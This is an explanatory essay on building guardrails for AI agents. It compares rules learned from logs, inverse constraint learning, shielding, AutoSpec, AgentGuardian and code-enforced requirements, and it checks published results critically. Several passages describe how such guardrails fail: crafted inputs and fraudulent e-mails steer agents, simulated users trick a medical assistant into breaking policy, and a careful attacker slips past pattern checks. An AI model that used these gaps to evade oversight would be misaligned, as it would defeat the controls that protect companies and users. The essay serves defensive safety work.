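Average accuracy is a poor test for rare but important cases, though. The 62 rules included guidance to reject an appeal if an earlier audit had settled the point and the customer offered no new evidence. The Python program omitted this guidance, which would have improved accuracy on the development cases by less than the team's threshold of two percentage points. On the 139 other cases, the program missed 23 of 32 rejections. Language models using the readable rules caught 22 of those 23, and their reasoning repeatedly cited this guidance. An auditor who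 read only the readable rules would have believed the company was applying a rule that its program didn't contain.

Maintainers also need to know why rules exist and why they were changed. The Python program records these reasons in dated comments. One records a preference for rejecting too many appeals over too few, because staff can review a rejection but can't reverse an approval. Yet the program approves by default every appeal that its earlier rules leave undecided, and it misses most rejections. Without the comment, a reader might think that default was deliberate.

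The hardest part is getting a reliable signal that a rule is wrong. Factory supervisors checked XCON's configurations and had a form for reporting faults. Pathologists checked PEIRS's comments, but customers of Pacific Knowledge Systems now issue more than 80 percent of their patient-specific reports without anyone checking them first. The delivery company's auditors still reviewed every case, but they saw the program's recommendation before deciding. Some may have gone along with its mistakes, which would hide faulty rules and inflate the accuracy figures. Zha and colleagues call this their most important methodological caveat.

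Complaints are not enough to keep the rules correct, because they mostly expose wrong refusals. A supplier will usually object if a company wrongly refuses an invoice, but nobody who has sent a fraudulent one will object to being paid. If the company revises its rules only in response to complaints, the rules will gradually become more permissive. To find wrongly approved invoices, someone has to check a random sample of approved ones without first being told that the program approved them.

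## Can prohibitions be learned from what an agent does?

Suppose an invoice agent has never paid more than $900. A program that distils rules from its logs may well produce "pay only if the amount is at most $900". The agent may have a spending limit, but it may instead refuse larger invoices because of a pointless habit left over from training, or it may never have received one. The log looks the same in all three cases, so a company looking for a guardrail could easily mistake the rule for a spending limit.

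Testing the agent on an invented $5,000 invoice helps a little. If the agent pays it, the $900 figure only reflected the invoices it happened to receive. If it refuses, the cause could still be a limit or a habit. Neither result shows whether the company should allow a $5,000 payment. To determine that, someone has to check the company's contracts, its accounting policy or the law.

### Observed, permitted and safe actions

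It helps to separate three sets, in which each member is an action together with the situation it occurs in. The observed set contains what the agent did in the log, the permitted set contains what a guardrail would let through, and the safe set contains what is actually acceptable. A constraint is sound if everything it permits is safe:

permitted ⊆ safe.

The observed set doesn't appear in this definition. Alshiekh and colleagues require a shield to be sound and to interfere as little as possible. The second requirement means that the permitted set should also cover as much of the safe set as it can.

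Distillation is instead meant to make the permitted set equal to whatever the policy does. The resulting guardrail is sound only if the policy never does anything unsafe, in which case the guardrail has nothing to block. Otherwise it permits the policy's flaws, as the three rules for the original invoice agent do.

Logs also leave out facts that safety depends on. Two payments to new bank details may have identical log entries even though someone phoned the supplier before only one of them. No rule built from the logged properties can permit that payment and block the other, so a sound rule has to block both.

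If a person has checked that every logged action was safe, a guardrail that permits only those actions in exactly the same situations is sound. But it would block nearly every new invoice, because the amount, date or supplier would differ. A usable guardrail has to generalise, and examples of safe actions don't show how far it can safely do so.

### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that a learner who sees only correct examples sometimes can't learn the rule behind them, however many it sees. He was thinking of children learning language, who mostly hear correct sentences and are rarely told which ones are incorrect. His theory treats a language as a set of sentences, and *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) shows that the argument works for sets of almost anything, so it also applies to safe payments.

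A learner has a list of candidate sets, one of which is the true set. It receives members of the true set one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every member eventually appears. After each example, it names a candidate. It succeeds if, from some point on, it names the right candidate and never changes its answer. Gold called this identification in the limit. To learn the whole list, the learner has to succeed whichever candidate is true and whatever order the examples come in.

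In Johnson's version of the theorem, no learner can do this if the list includes both an endless chain of sets, each containing the previous one and something more, and the set that combines them all. The whole-dollar spending limits "up to $1", "up to $2" and so on form such a chain, with "no limit" as the combined set.

To see why, we can show any learner payments of $1 until it answers "up to $1", then add payments of $2 until it answers "up to $2", and so on. There are two possibilities.

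- The learner keeps moving to the next limit forever. The payments then include every amount, so the truth is "no limit", and the learner never settles on that.
- At some stage the learner fails to settle on the new limit, either because it sticks to an old one or because it jumps to "no limit". Repeating the payments from that stage forever makes the new limit the truth, and the learner gets it wrong.

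A learner that always guesses that the limit is the largest payment so far will eventually find any finite limit, but it will never correctly conclude that there is no limit. One that switches its guess to "no limit" after 1,000 invoices will be wrong whenever a limit exists. Johnson points out that the theorem also covers learners that treat a long absence as evidence, such as one that sees 10,000 small payments and concludes that large ones are forbidden.

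For a guardrail, being too loose is worse than being too strict. If every payment in the log was safe and the true constraint is a limit on the amount, the rule "no more than the largest payment so far" is always sound and at worst too strict. Gold's theorem rules out a general method that is certain to find the exact constraint, but it doesn't rule out finding a sound one.

The theorem also depends on the list of candidates. Any finite list is learnable, so the theorem doesn't rule out learning for a company that considers only whole-dollar limits up to a million. This helps little in practice, because identification in the limit has no deadline. Suppose there are just two candidates, $1,000 and $5,000, and the company wants an answer after a fixed number of invoices. If all of those are below $1,000, no learner can tell which limit applies, and another million small invoices won't help.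 Johnson doubts that the theorem has much bearing on real children, partly because it requires success on every possible sequence of sentences, however odd. Invoices don't arrive in a deliberately misleading order either, but an ordinary log can still contain no large ones.

Examples of safe actions alone are enough to check a proposed guardrail only when they are also enough to find the exact limit. This follows from a result in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, where Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) studied how to check whether everything a language model can output lies within the set of correct statements. They proved that a checker which sees only correct examples can succeed for a list of candidate sets exactly when a learner could identify the true one. Checking a guardrail for soundness is the same problem, with permitted actions in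 place of outputs and safe actions in place of correct statements. For instance, a guardrail that permits payments of any size is sound only if there is no limit, and safe payments alone can't show whether there is one.

Karbasi and colleagues show that the checker can succeed for every countable list of candidates if it also receives incorrect statements labelled as such. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) shows that a learner with both kinds of example can identify the true set, and that its chance of error falls exponentially as random examples accumulate. For example, a single $1,000 payment labelled unsafe rules out "no limit" and every limit from $1,000 upwards. If a $900 payment was safe, only 100 whole-dollar limits remain.

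The proofs assume that every possible action eventually appears with a correct label, which no company will manage. The labels also have to come from someone who knows which actions are safe. The agent's own refusals can't serve as labels, because a refusal may also be only a habit.

Prior knowledge can replace some of the labels. If the company only sets limits of $500, $1,000 or $5,000, one safe payment of $900 leaves two candidates. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 which lists of candidate rules can be learned from correct examples alone. Each candidate must have a finite set of allowed payments that no smaller candidate fully contains. For the $5,000 limit, a single payment of $5,000 is enough, because every smaller limit excludes it. "No limit" has no such set if every finite limit is also a candidate, since any finite set of payments fits under some finite limit.

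### Inferring a ban from a missed reward

Inverse constraint learning adds an assumption about what the agent is trying to achieve. If an expert passes up an option that would have earned more reward, a constraint must have ruled it out. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two bridges. The expert takes the longer route over the upper bridge because a lion is sitting on the lower one. The simulator used for training contains no lion, so an agent trained there to arrive quickly would take the lower bridge. An agent that noticed the expert's detour could infer that the lower bridge is forbidden without knowing why.

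This would help with the $900 question. If the agent earns a reward for every invoice it pays and still turns down larger ones, the gap in the log isn't just due to a lack of larger invoices. But the method can't distinguish a limit from a habit, because it assumes that the expert acts almost optimally, and an optimal agent would have no pointless habits.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a calculation. They assume that an agent usually chooses well. The probability of a route is proportional to e^R, where R is the route's total reward, and forbidden routes have probability zero. Forbidding a route the expert never took makes the remaining routes more probable, including those the expert did take. The best constraint therefore forbids the routes with the highest combined probability without forbidding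 any the expert took.

Take an invented case with three routes, in which the expert chose the middle one ten times out of ten.

| Constraint | Short route | Middle route | Long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| Short route forbidden | 0% | 95% | 5% |
| Short and long routes forbidden | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Forbidding the short route makes ten choices of the middle route about 9,500 times more probable (0.95¹⁰ / 0.38¹⁰). Forbidding the long route as well raises the probability of those ten choices from 60 percent to 100 percent, so the constraint that fits best forbids everything the expert didn't do and therefore only describes the log. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that this always happens if the method can choose any constraint.

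Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering only simple constraints, each on one state, one kind of action or one feature of the environment. Their method adds constraints one at a time and stops when the next would bring the predicted routes only slightly closer to the observed ones. It measures closeness by the KL divergence, which in this example is minus the natural logarithm of the middle route's probability. Banning the short route reduces the divergence by 0.92, and the second ban would reduce it by only 0.05. Their threshold is 0.1, so the method would forbid only the short route.

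The same caution makes the method miss real prohibitions. In a test on a nine-by-nine grid, the true constraints included a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom right-hand corner, so the agent had almost no reason to make that move, and the method could not infer the ban from the move's absence in 100 demonstrations. This would be a serious gap in a guardrail. An invoice agent may have had no reason so far to send money abroad, so a guardrail learned from its behavior could lack a ban on doing so when a fraudulent e-mail gives it a reason.

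The method did better with people. Scobee and Sastry first used walks across an empty room to learn which routes people prefer, then recorded 16 volunteers crossing the room with an obstacle on the floor. The method correctly inferred that something was in the middle of the room, but it also wrongly marked three clear squares as forbidden. It missed part of the obstacle, and lowering the threshold to find the rest could have added more false squares.

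For agents, the more important condition is that the demonstrations come from an expert who already respects the constraint. The method never forbids anything that appears in a demonstration, so one payment to a fraudster's new account stops it from learning a ban on such payments. Payments that auditors have checked one by one might meet this condition, but the unchecked logs of the agent that the guardrail is meant to restrain do not.

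### Later methods

Scobee and Sastry's calculation requires a complete model of the environment with a finite number of states, and it is exact only if each action has a single possible outcome. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extended it to uncertain outcomes and to experts who accept some risk. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of simple constraints with a neural network. Their program trains an agent to maximise reward under the current constraint, compares its behaviour with the expert's, and adjusts the network to forbid what only the agent does. A penalty discourages unnecessary bans. This method does not require a model of the environment, but the constraint it learns is a neural network that people cannot read.

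It also judges each step separately, so it can't express "telephone before paying" unless the situation includes a record of the call. *ILCL* (2025) learns constraints in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, and tests them in randomly generated environments not used for learning.

All these methods require a known reward. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) explain in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many combinations of reward and constraint can account for the same demonstrations. Someone who never eats shellfish, for example, may be allergic or may dislike the taste. Researchers therefore usually take the reward as given and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data. This is reasonable for a robot that earns points for distance covered, but the reward of an agent that answers e-mail is much harder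 to write down.

Some definitions in the field simply assume that whatever experts don't do is prohibited. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes a function that gives the probability that an action is safe, and explains "safe" as "within the distribution of expert demonstrations". Liu and colleagues write that if no expert visited some places, "it is reasonable to infer that these locations must be unsafe". That inference is reasonable in their simulations because the forbidden places are where the rewards are highest, but an invoice agent's log lacks some actions for many ordinary reasons other than prohibition.

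Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, generate the examples of violations that an expert's demonstrations lack. They prove that if the expert is optimal, any alternative that would have earned more reward must break a constraint at some point, provided the comparison includes the best continuation afterwards that obeys the constraints. Their program learns from the demonstrations how the environment responds, makes small random changes to the expert's actions, and simulates the results. It treats the changed versions that earn more reward as examples of violations, so nothing dangerous has to happen in reality.

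When Zhang and colleagues gave the program the form of the constraint, it could often find the missing number from one demonstration. A simulated running robot had to stay at or above position −3, and the program's estimate was −2.98. For a four-legged robot with the same boundary, the estimate was −2.05. That error is large, but the constraint is still sound because it is too strict, and for a guardrail the direction of an error matters more than its size. An older method, ICSDICE, put the same boundary at −3.99, which would let the robot go almost a full unit into the forbidden zone.

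Without being told the form, the program did much better than ICSDICE but did not eliminate violations. In tests on the four-legged robot, steps in the forbidden zone fell from about 82 to 15 per 1,000. In four simulated mazes, robots that planned with the learned constraints spent 4 to 9 percent of their time inside obstacles. Some of this came from cutting across corners, since even robots that knew the true obstacles spent up to 6 percent of their time inside them. But in the maze with a round obstacle, robots with the learned map were inside it 8 percent of the time, while robots with the true map never hit it.

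### What the learned constraint describes

Even a perfect method may not recover the prohibition that the expert had in mind. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, consider a driver under the prohibition "don't hit a tree". A good driver also never gets so close to a tree, at such a speed, that a crash is unavoidable. The backward reachable tube is control engineers' name for the set of all states from which failure is unavoidable, including the failures themselves.

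Qadri and colleagues prove that an expert who avoids the trees and one who avoids the whole tube have the same best policies, because anyone who enters the tube will hit a tree. Demonstrations therefore can't reveal which prohibition the expert was following. Their main theorem shows that an idealised version of inverse constraint learning recovers the tube. The proof divides how often an unconstrained agent visits each state by how often the expert does. Inside the tube the expert's frequency is zero, so the ratio is infinite and the method marks the state as forbidden. The theorem assumes that the expert visits every state outside the tube at least occasionally, because otherwise the method would also forbid safe states that the expert never reached.

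The size of the tube depends on the vehicle. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can slow by 8 metres per second every second needs 25 metres to stop (20² / (2 × 8)). A loaded lorry that brakes half as hard needs 50. At that speed, a constraint learned from the car would allow the lorry to come within 30 metres of a tree, which is too close for it to stop. The car could safely follow a constraint learned from the lorry, but it would have to brake earlier than necessary.

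Qadri and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation where two vehicles, one nimble and one sluggish, had to avoid the same round obstacle. They learned a constraint for each vehicle from about 200 demonstrations. The sluggish vehicle's constraint was larger, and both constraints roughly matched the tubes that a standard solver had computed. They note that a constraint learned from a nimble system can still serve a sluggish one if the sluggish one plans ahead to avoid entering it. A guardrail that checks only the next action does not plan ahead.

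Rules learned from an agent's logs can become unsafe when its environment changes. Suppose a company's invoice agent uses a bank that allows any payment to be cancelled within 24 hours. Paying a doubtful invoice and checking it that afternoon is safe, so the logs may contain many such payments. If the company switches to instant transfers, the same action becomes irreversible, even though the agent and the accounting policy haven't changed. Rules learned from the old logs would still permit it.

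The tube is useful as long as the system stays the same, because a guardrail has to act before harm becomes unavoidable. Learning the tube from demonstrations could spare engineers a difficult computation. To get closer to the original prohibition, Qadri and colleagues also suggest learning constraints from several systems with different dynamics and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids.

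### Computing a shield

Shielding starts from a written prohibition and computes the tube from it. The method of Alshiekh and colleagues needs a specification of what must never happen and a rough model of how the environment can respond. It does not use the agent's past behaviour.

Their main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the inlet valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second whether the valve is open or closed. Once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. A computer builds the shield as follows.

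1. It turns the specification into a state machine with an error state for any violation, and the model of the tank into another state machine.
2. It combines the two into a game. In each round, the environment chooses any flow the model allows, and the controller opens or closes the valve. The controller loses if the game reaches an error.
3. It removes every state in which the environment can force an error whatever the controller does. Other states may then have no safe move left, so it removes those too, and repeats this until nothing changes. The states that remain are called the winning region.
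4. In each remaining state, the shield permits exactly those actions that are certain to stay inside the winning region.

The combined game for the tank has 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in each second for three seconds and nothing flows out, so a level of 93 rises to 99, but a level of 94 reaches the limit of 100. The 93-litre threshold follows from the prohibition and the model, and isn't written into the specification.

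A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. The second kind works with an agent that is already trained. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that both kinds enforce the specification as long as the real environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model, so the set of permitted actions is as large as it can be without losing that guarantee.

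The proof doesn't depend on how the agent works or how well it has learned. In a driving simulation, an agent without a shield was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while a shielded one never crashed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) likewise reports that, among agents that can see only part of their situation, only the shielded ones never broke the specification.

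The guarantee holds only if the specification and the model are correct. If the inlet could deliver 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres might bring the level to 102, and the guarantee would not apply. Alshiekh and colleagues consider the need for a model their method's main drawback, but argue that it is unavoidable wherever the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* removes much of the work of building a model for simulated grid worlds by generating it automatically from the environment's code, but no such code exists for the suppliers, banks and fraudsters a company deals with.

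Simple shields are still feasible for an invoice agent. The specification might forbid paying new bank details before a telephone call to the supplier, and paying one supplier more than $5,000 a week without a manager's approval. The shield then only has to track which calls have taken place and how much each supplier has received that week. If ten $900 invoices arrive from the same supplier in a week, it allows five payments and blocks the sixth, which would bring the total to $5,400. But the shield can't verify that the person who answered the telephone worked for the supplier, because its model only records whether a call took place.

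### Proposals and alarms

Shielding needs a specification from somewhere else, and learned constraints are most useful for supplying it. Many sensible prohibitions are hard to write down, and an expert may follow one for years without stating it. Liu and colleagues give the example of drivers, who adjust their speed and distance from other cars to suit the traffic, weather and local custom. Qadri and colleagues mention off-road vehicles, which must avoid any ground that would tip them over.

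If a program reports that an agent has never paid more than $900, the accounts department can ask why, which it might not have thought to do. Someone may recognise an unwritten limit, or find that larger invoices go to another office. If a person has to approve each proposed rule before it takes effect, a wrong one wastes only a few minutes. The reviewer should also see whether the agent ever received an invoice above $900, because three hundred refusals above that amount are much better evidence of a rule than three hundred payments below it.

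Learned constraints can also flag changes in behaviour. Scobee and Sastry used them this way in the experiment with the volunteers, starting from how people crossed the empty room and looking for what had changed. A company could learn an invoice agent's usual behaviour from one quarter and compare it with the next. If the agent stops paying a supplier it used to pay every week, either the agent or the invoices have changed.

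An alarm doesn't have to be sound, because it only flags something as unusual. If a genuine $5,000 invoice arrives, a guardrail with a false $900 limit blocks the payment, while an alarm with the same limit sends the invoice to a person. Compton and colleagues' thyroid program used stored ranges as alarms, and most of its warnings were false but quick to dismiss.

An alarm of this kind will miss any unsafe action that the agent takes routinely. If the agent has always paid small invoices even when the bank details have changed, the alarm will treat such payments as normal. Random checks of ordinary payments are the only way to find them. Each random check and each alarm that a person investigates also produces a labelled example. Those labelled unsafe are counterexamples that the agent's own behaviour could never supply.

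## How well do rules work as guardrails for language-model agents?

Companies that run language-model agents often already have labelled examples, because each time a person approves or rejects an action the agent asks to take, that answer is a label. Ma and colleagues use such labels in AutoSpec to revise experts' safety rules. Other guardrails take their rules from runs assumed to be safe, or from written requirements alone. The three kinds of guardrail fail in different ways, and researchers have tested them so differently that their scores are hard to compare.

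### Revising expert rules from labelled traces

AutoSpec needs the experts' rules, a set of traces labelled safe or unsafe, and a library of predicates. Each predicate is a short program that checks one property of an event, such as whether a command deletes files or whether a robot is carrying liquid. The library has 16 to 24 predicates for each kind of agent, and AutoSpec can't create new ones. A trace counts as unsafe if any rule matches any event in it.

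AutoSpec works in rounds:

1. It runs the current rules on all the labelled traces and collects the counterexamples, which are the safe traces that the rules flag and the unsafe ones they miss.
2. It looks for the smallest combination of predicates that is true of the missed traces and false of the wrongly flagged ones. For this it uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that searches for logical formulas to fit positive and negative examples.
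3. It turns those predicates into possible edits. An edit can add a condition to a rule, add an exception, drop a condition or create a new rule.
4. It tests the edited rule sets on all the labelled traces and keeps the one with the highest F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged traces that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe traces that the rules flag).
5. It stops when no edit improves the score, when the score reaches a target, or when it runs out of rounds.

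In an illustrative example, AutoSpec starts with a single rule that blocks every network call. In the first round, it finds nine safe scripts that the rule flags only because they install software with a package manager, so it adds an exception for package managers. In the second round, it finds an unsafe script that the network-call predicate misses because the script sends out stolen credentials through a separate process. It then adds a rule that blocks scripts that both read credentials and contact an outside host.

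The new rule may not work as written. AutoSpec's rules test one event at a time, but the script reads the credentials at one step and contacts the host at another. The rule can match only if one of its predicates also tracks earlier steps. Ma and colleagues allow for such predicates, but someone has to write them.

Like AutoSpec, ripple-down rules grow from individual mistakes, but AutoSpec edits existing rules, so it must retest every stored trace after each change. The search takes about 20 seconds on a laptop for a code-running agent. The search depends heavily on inductive logic programming. When Ma and colleagues replaced that step with a simpler ranking of predicates, the final F1 fell from 0.98 to 0.20 for the code-running agent and from 0.93 to 0.76 for household robots.

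F1 is a questionable target for a guardrail because it can rise even when the rules let more unsafe actions through. In the main test on code, the experts' rules caught 37 unsafe traces, missed one and raised 31 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.70. An exception that removed 20 false alarms but let three more unsafe traces through would raise F1 to 0.82, so AutoSpec would rank the new rules higher. Before a revision takes effect, a person should therefore review every unsafe trace that it would newly let through.

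### Checking AutoSpec's results

Ma and colleagues used 191 traces from an agent that runs Python code, 91 of them unsafe, and 100 traces from simulated household robots, 52 of them unsafe. The table compares AutoSpec with the experts' rules it started from and with a language model that classified traces after seeing five safe and five unsafe examples.

| Agent and guardrail | Precision | Recall | False alarms | Unsafe traces missed |
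|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, expert rules | 54.4% | 97.4% | 31 | 1 |
| Code, language model | 100% | 68.4% | 0 | 12 |
| Code, AutoSpec | 96.0% | 100% | 2 | 0 |
| Robots, expert rules | 100% | 32.7% | 0 | 35 |
| Robots, language model | 84.2% | 92.3% | 9 | 4 |
| Robots, AutoSpec | 92.5% | 94.2% | 4 | 3 |

The experts' rules were too strict for code and far too lax for robots. AutoSpec appears to correct both problems, but some of the figures don't match the description of the test.

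The first two code rows imply that the test included 38 unsafe traces. If AutoSpec caught all 38 and raised two false alarms, its precision was 38 out of 40, or 95 percent, slightly below the reported 96. The robot rows have a more serious problem. Ma and colleagues state that they tested AutoSpec on traces it had not learned from, but missing 35 unsafe traces at a recall of 32.7 percent implies a total of 52, the number of unsafe robot traces in the entire data set. AutoSpec's F1 for each agent also equals its F1 on the traces it learned from. The robot results therefore probably include training traces, and the code results may too.

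A test on held-out traces is more informative. AutoSpec learned rules from 70 percent of the traces, and Ma and colleagues tested them on the remaining 30 percent. The rules' F1 was 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots. The language model's F1 in the main robot test was 0.881, so it isn't clear that AutoSpec does better than a classifier on robot traces. The two robot scores come from different sets of traces, and the held-out set had only about 30, so different results on a few traces could reverse their order.

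The safe code traces may also have made the task easier. Another language model wrote them as harmless counterparts of the unsafe ones and was instructed to avoid triggering the security predicates. AutoSpec builds its rules from those predicates, so the instructions helped to separate the two groups in advance. The experts' rules still raised 31 false alarms, so the separation was incomplete, and Ma and colleagues consider the test deliberately hard because the safe and unsafe tasks are similar. But in ordinary use, code isn't written to avoid a guardrail's predicates, so false alarms would probably be more common. The code traces also averaged only 1.4 events, which makes them a poor test of harm that builds up over several steps.

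Ten practitioners rated AutoSpec's rules 4.97 out of 5 for interpretability, compared with 3.45 for the language model's explanations. They also trusted the rules more. However, the practitioners saw the correct label for every trace and weren't asked to look for faulty rules, so the study doesn't establish whether they would notice one.

### Permissions inferred from trial runs

A company without labelled data can record its agent during a trial period and afterwards permit only similar behaviour. *AGENTGUARDIAN* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that works this way. AgentGuardian records the agent's tool calls while users give it ordinary tasks, on the assumption that nothing harmful happens during the trial. It then derives three kinds of limit from these records.

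- **Order.** AgentGuardian permits only the sequences of tools that it saw in the trial. A research agent, for example, may list the files in a folder, then read them, then search the web. The state machines that Cho and colleagues built from logs remember only the latest action, but AgentGuardian checks all the earlier tools as well.
- **Inputs.** It turns each tool call into a list of 150 numbers, groups similar calls and writes a text pattern for the inputs in each group. A language model then merges the patterns into a shorter set.
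- **Quantities.** The longest input, the longest processing time and the earliest and latest hours in the trial become limits. In the tests, Abaev and colleagues allowed up to twice the recorded value for everything except the time of day.

The third kind repeats the mistake of turning "never paid more than $900" into a spending limit. The second is riskier because generalising from examples can permit inputs that nobody has checked, so the resulting constraint may be unsound.

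Abaev and colleagues print a rule that, according to its caption, lets the research agent read text files only in two folders, called Cars and AI. The pattern lists these folders, but it also has a third alternative that accepts any path without spaces that starts with "./" and ends in ".txt", which makes the two folder restrictions pointless. The pattern even accepts "./../payroll/salaries.txt", which lies outside the agent's own folder. Anyone who read only the caption would think the agent was much more restricted than it is.

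Abaev and colleagues found that text patterns became stricter as the trial got longer, even though each new run can only add to what the agent has done. With ten trial runs, the pattern for writing files accepted almost any text, while 60 runs produced a much narrower one. Ten varied examples presumably had too little in common for the program to find a useful pattern, so a short trial can leave the agent almost unrestricted.

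AgentGuardian was tested on two applications, one that researches a topic and e-mails a summary, and one that diagnoses computer problems. Each application ran 60 ordinary tasks in the trial, then 40 more ordinary tasks and ten that should trigger the guardrail in the test. AgentGuardian caught 18 of the 20 bad tasks and wrongly blocked 8 of the 80 ordinary ones. Half of the false alarms involved unusually long inputs or processing times, and the rest involved legitimate sequences of tools that had not come up in the trial.

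In another six ordinary tasks, AgentGuardian flagged mistakes the agent had made, such as inventing a file name. Abaev and colleagues reasonably don't count these as false alarms, but with them included, 14 of the 80 ordinary tasks set off the guardrail.

With only 20 bad tasks, the true rate of missed attacks could plausibly be between 1 and 32 percent. Some of the published examples are crude, such as an e-mail address with two @ signs. Others add a suspicious command to a routine complaint about a slow computer. A careful attacker would use only permitted tools and plausible inputs. Abaev and colleagues acknowledge that text patterns can't reliably distinguish harmless from malicious instructions in free text.

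### Why rare attacks produce so many false alarms

Tests like these include far more attacks than most agents will meet. A fifth of AgentGuardian's test tasks and about half of AutoSpec's traces were unsafe. In use, nearly all actions are safe, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many more false alarms than true ones.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are unsafe. A guardrail catches 95 percent of the unsafe actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the safe ones.

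| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Fewer than one in 100 of the guardrail's alarms are for unsafe actions, but its precision would be 99 percent on a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe actions.

This guardrail misses five unsafe actions whether or not a person reviews its alarms. If each alarm takes a minute to check, reviewing them all takes 168 hours, and the reviewer will probably start approving flagged actions without much thought after the first hundred or so false alarms. If the guardrail blocks actions without review, it stops 9,999 legitimate ones.

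For half of its alarms to be real, the guardrail could wrongly flag at most about one safe action in 10,500. Showing with 95 percent confidence that it meets this standard would require testing it on more than 31,000 safe actions without a false alarm, but AutoSpec's larger data set has only 100 safe traces. AgentGuardian's results are even further from this standard. If one task in 1,000 were an attack, then at its measured rates it would stop nine attacks and 999 ordinary requests in 10,000 tasks.

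False alarms are less of a problem for a rule that states exactly what the company wants. If the company requires a manager's approval for refunds above $500, a guardrail that enforces this will stop many honest refunds, but none of those stops is a mistake, because the company wants a manager to see all of them. False alarms arise when a rule relies on an indirect sign of harm, such as an unusually long input. This is one reason to start from written requirements where they exist.

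### Checks written from requirements

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, looked at how many requirements a company could enforce with ordinary program code. They call such checks symbolic guardrails, in contrast to guardrails that use a language model to judge compliance.

A review of 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents found few requirements to study. Sixty-one percent of the benchmarks gave the agent no safety requirements, and another 24 percent gave only goals such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", without explaining what "unsafe" meant. Only seven had requirements that someone could check against the agent's actions, and nearly all of those were for agents with a narrow job, such as changing airline bookings.

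Hong and colleagues chose an airline assistant and an in-car voice assistant from this group. They added a medical records assistant and wrote its policy using language models and a standard hazard analysis method. They then sorted the requirements by whether code could enforce them.

| Assistant | Requirements | Enforceable in code |
|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | 51 | 42 |
| In-car voice | 18 | 17 |
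| Medical records | 57 | 34 |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Checking a tool call's inputs before carrying it out was enough for about two-thirds of the enforceable requirements. For instance, the program checks that a ticket belongs to the user before cancelling it. Most of the others needed a fixed format, a standard reply or a confirmation from the user. Only five needed something more elaborate, such as tracking the order of actions. The share of requirements that were enforceable depends a lot on the policy. It was 86 percent for those that came with the benchmarks and 60 percent for those written for the medical assistant.

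The requirements that code could not enforce fell into four groups:

- how the assistant speaks, such as keeping a neutral tone
- not making up information
- following a procedure in conversation, such as asking for the customer's details before the trip details
- anything that takes common sense to interpret

One rule in the last group forbids the airline assistant from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code can't reliably detect whether a customer has asked. It could block the compensation tool until the customer types "compensation", but that would be a different requirement, and many customers with a good claim would never type the word.

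Hong and colleagues then ran the assistants with and without guardrails. In both cases, the agent's instructions contained the full policy.

| Assistant and model | Tasks with a violation, no guardrail | Tasks completed, no guardrail | Tasks completed, with guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car voice, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
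| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The agents often broke requirements in their instructions. When simulated users tried to trick the medical assistant, it broke them in 62 percent of tasks. Newer models probably do better, as GPT-5 did compared with GPT-4o, but a few lines of code can prevent these mistakes.

The guardrails did not reduce the number of tasks completed. The increases in completion were statistically significant for the in-car and medical assistants but not for the airline. Hong and colleagues suggest that completion rose because a blocked agent gets an error message explaining the problem, so it can try something else instead of finishing with a wrong result.

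Hong and colleagues report no violations with the guardrails in place, but this result was guaranteed because they counted violations with the same checks that the guardrail uses to reject calls. A mistake in a check would therefore not show up in this count. The guarantee also depends on the information that each check receives. In the airline test, the agent supplies the user ID that the program compares with the ticket's owner, so this check alone can't show that the person in the conversation is that user.

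Even so, these checks have an advantage over rules learned from logs. The airline's rule against cancelling a departed flight works the first time a customer asks to cancel one. AutoSpec could add such a rule only after someone had labelled an example as unsafe. AgentGuardian might block the request because it was unfamiliar, but it would block an unfamiliar legitimate request for the same reason.

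### Translating requirements automatically

Hong and colleagues wrote their checks by hand and covered only 23 of the 88 rules in the full medical policy. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, tried to cover more of the policy by having a language model translate it into Cedar, Amazon's language for permission rules.

Their program gives a language model the agent's instructions, the definitions of its tools and the written policy. The model drafts Cedar rules, and a conventional program rejects drafts that contain syntax errors, refer to things that don't exist, contradict each other or can never have any effect. A second language model then judges whether the rules match the meaning of the original text. The first model uses the feedback from both checks to write another draft. Once the rules are in use, the Cedar engine applies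 them the same way every time and persuasion can't change its decisions, although only a language model has checked that the rules match the policy's meaning.

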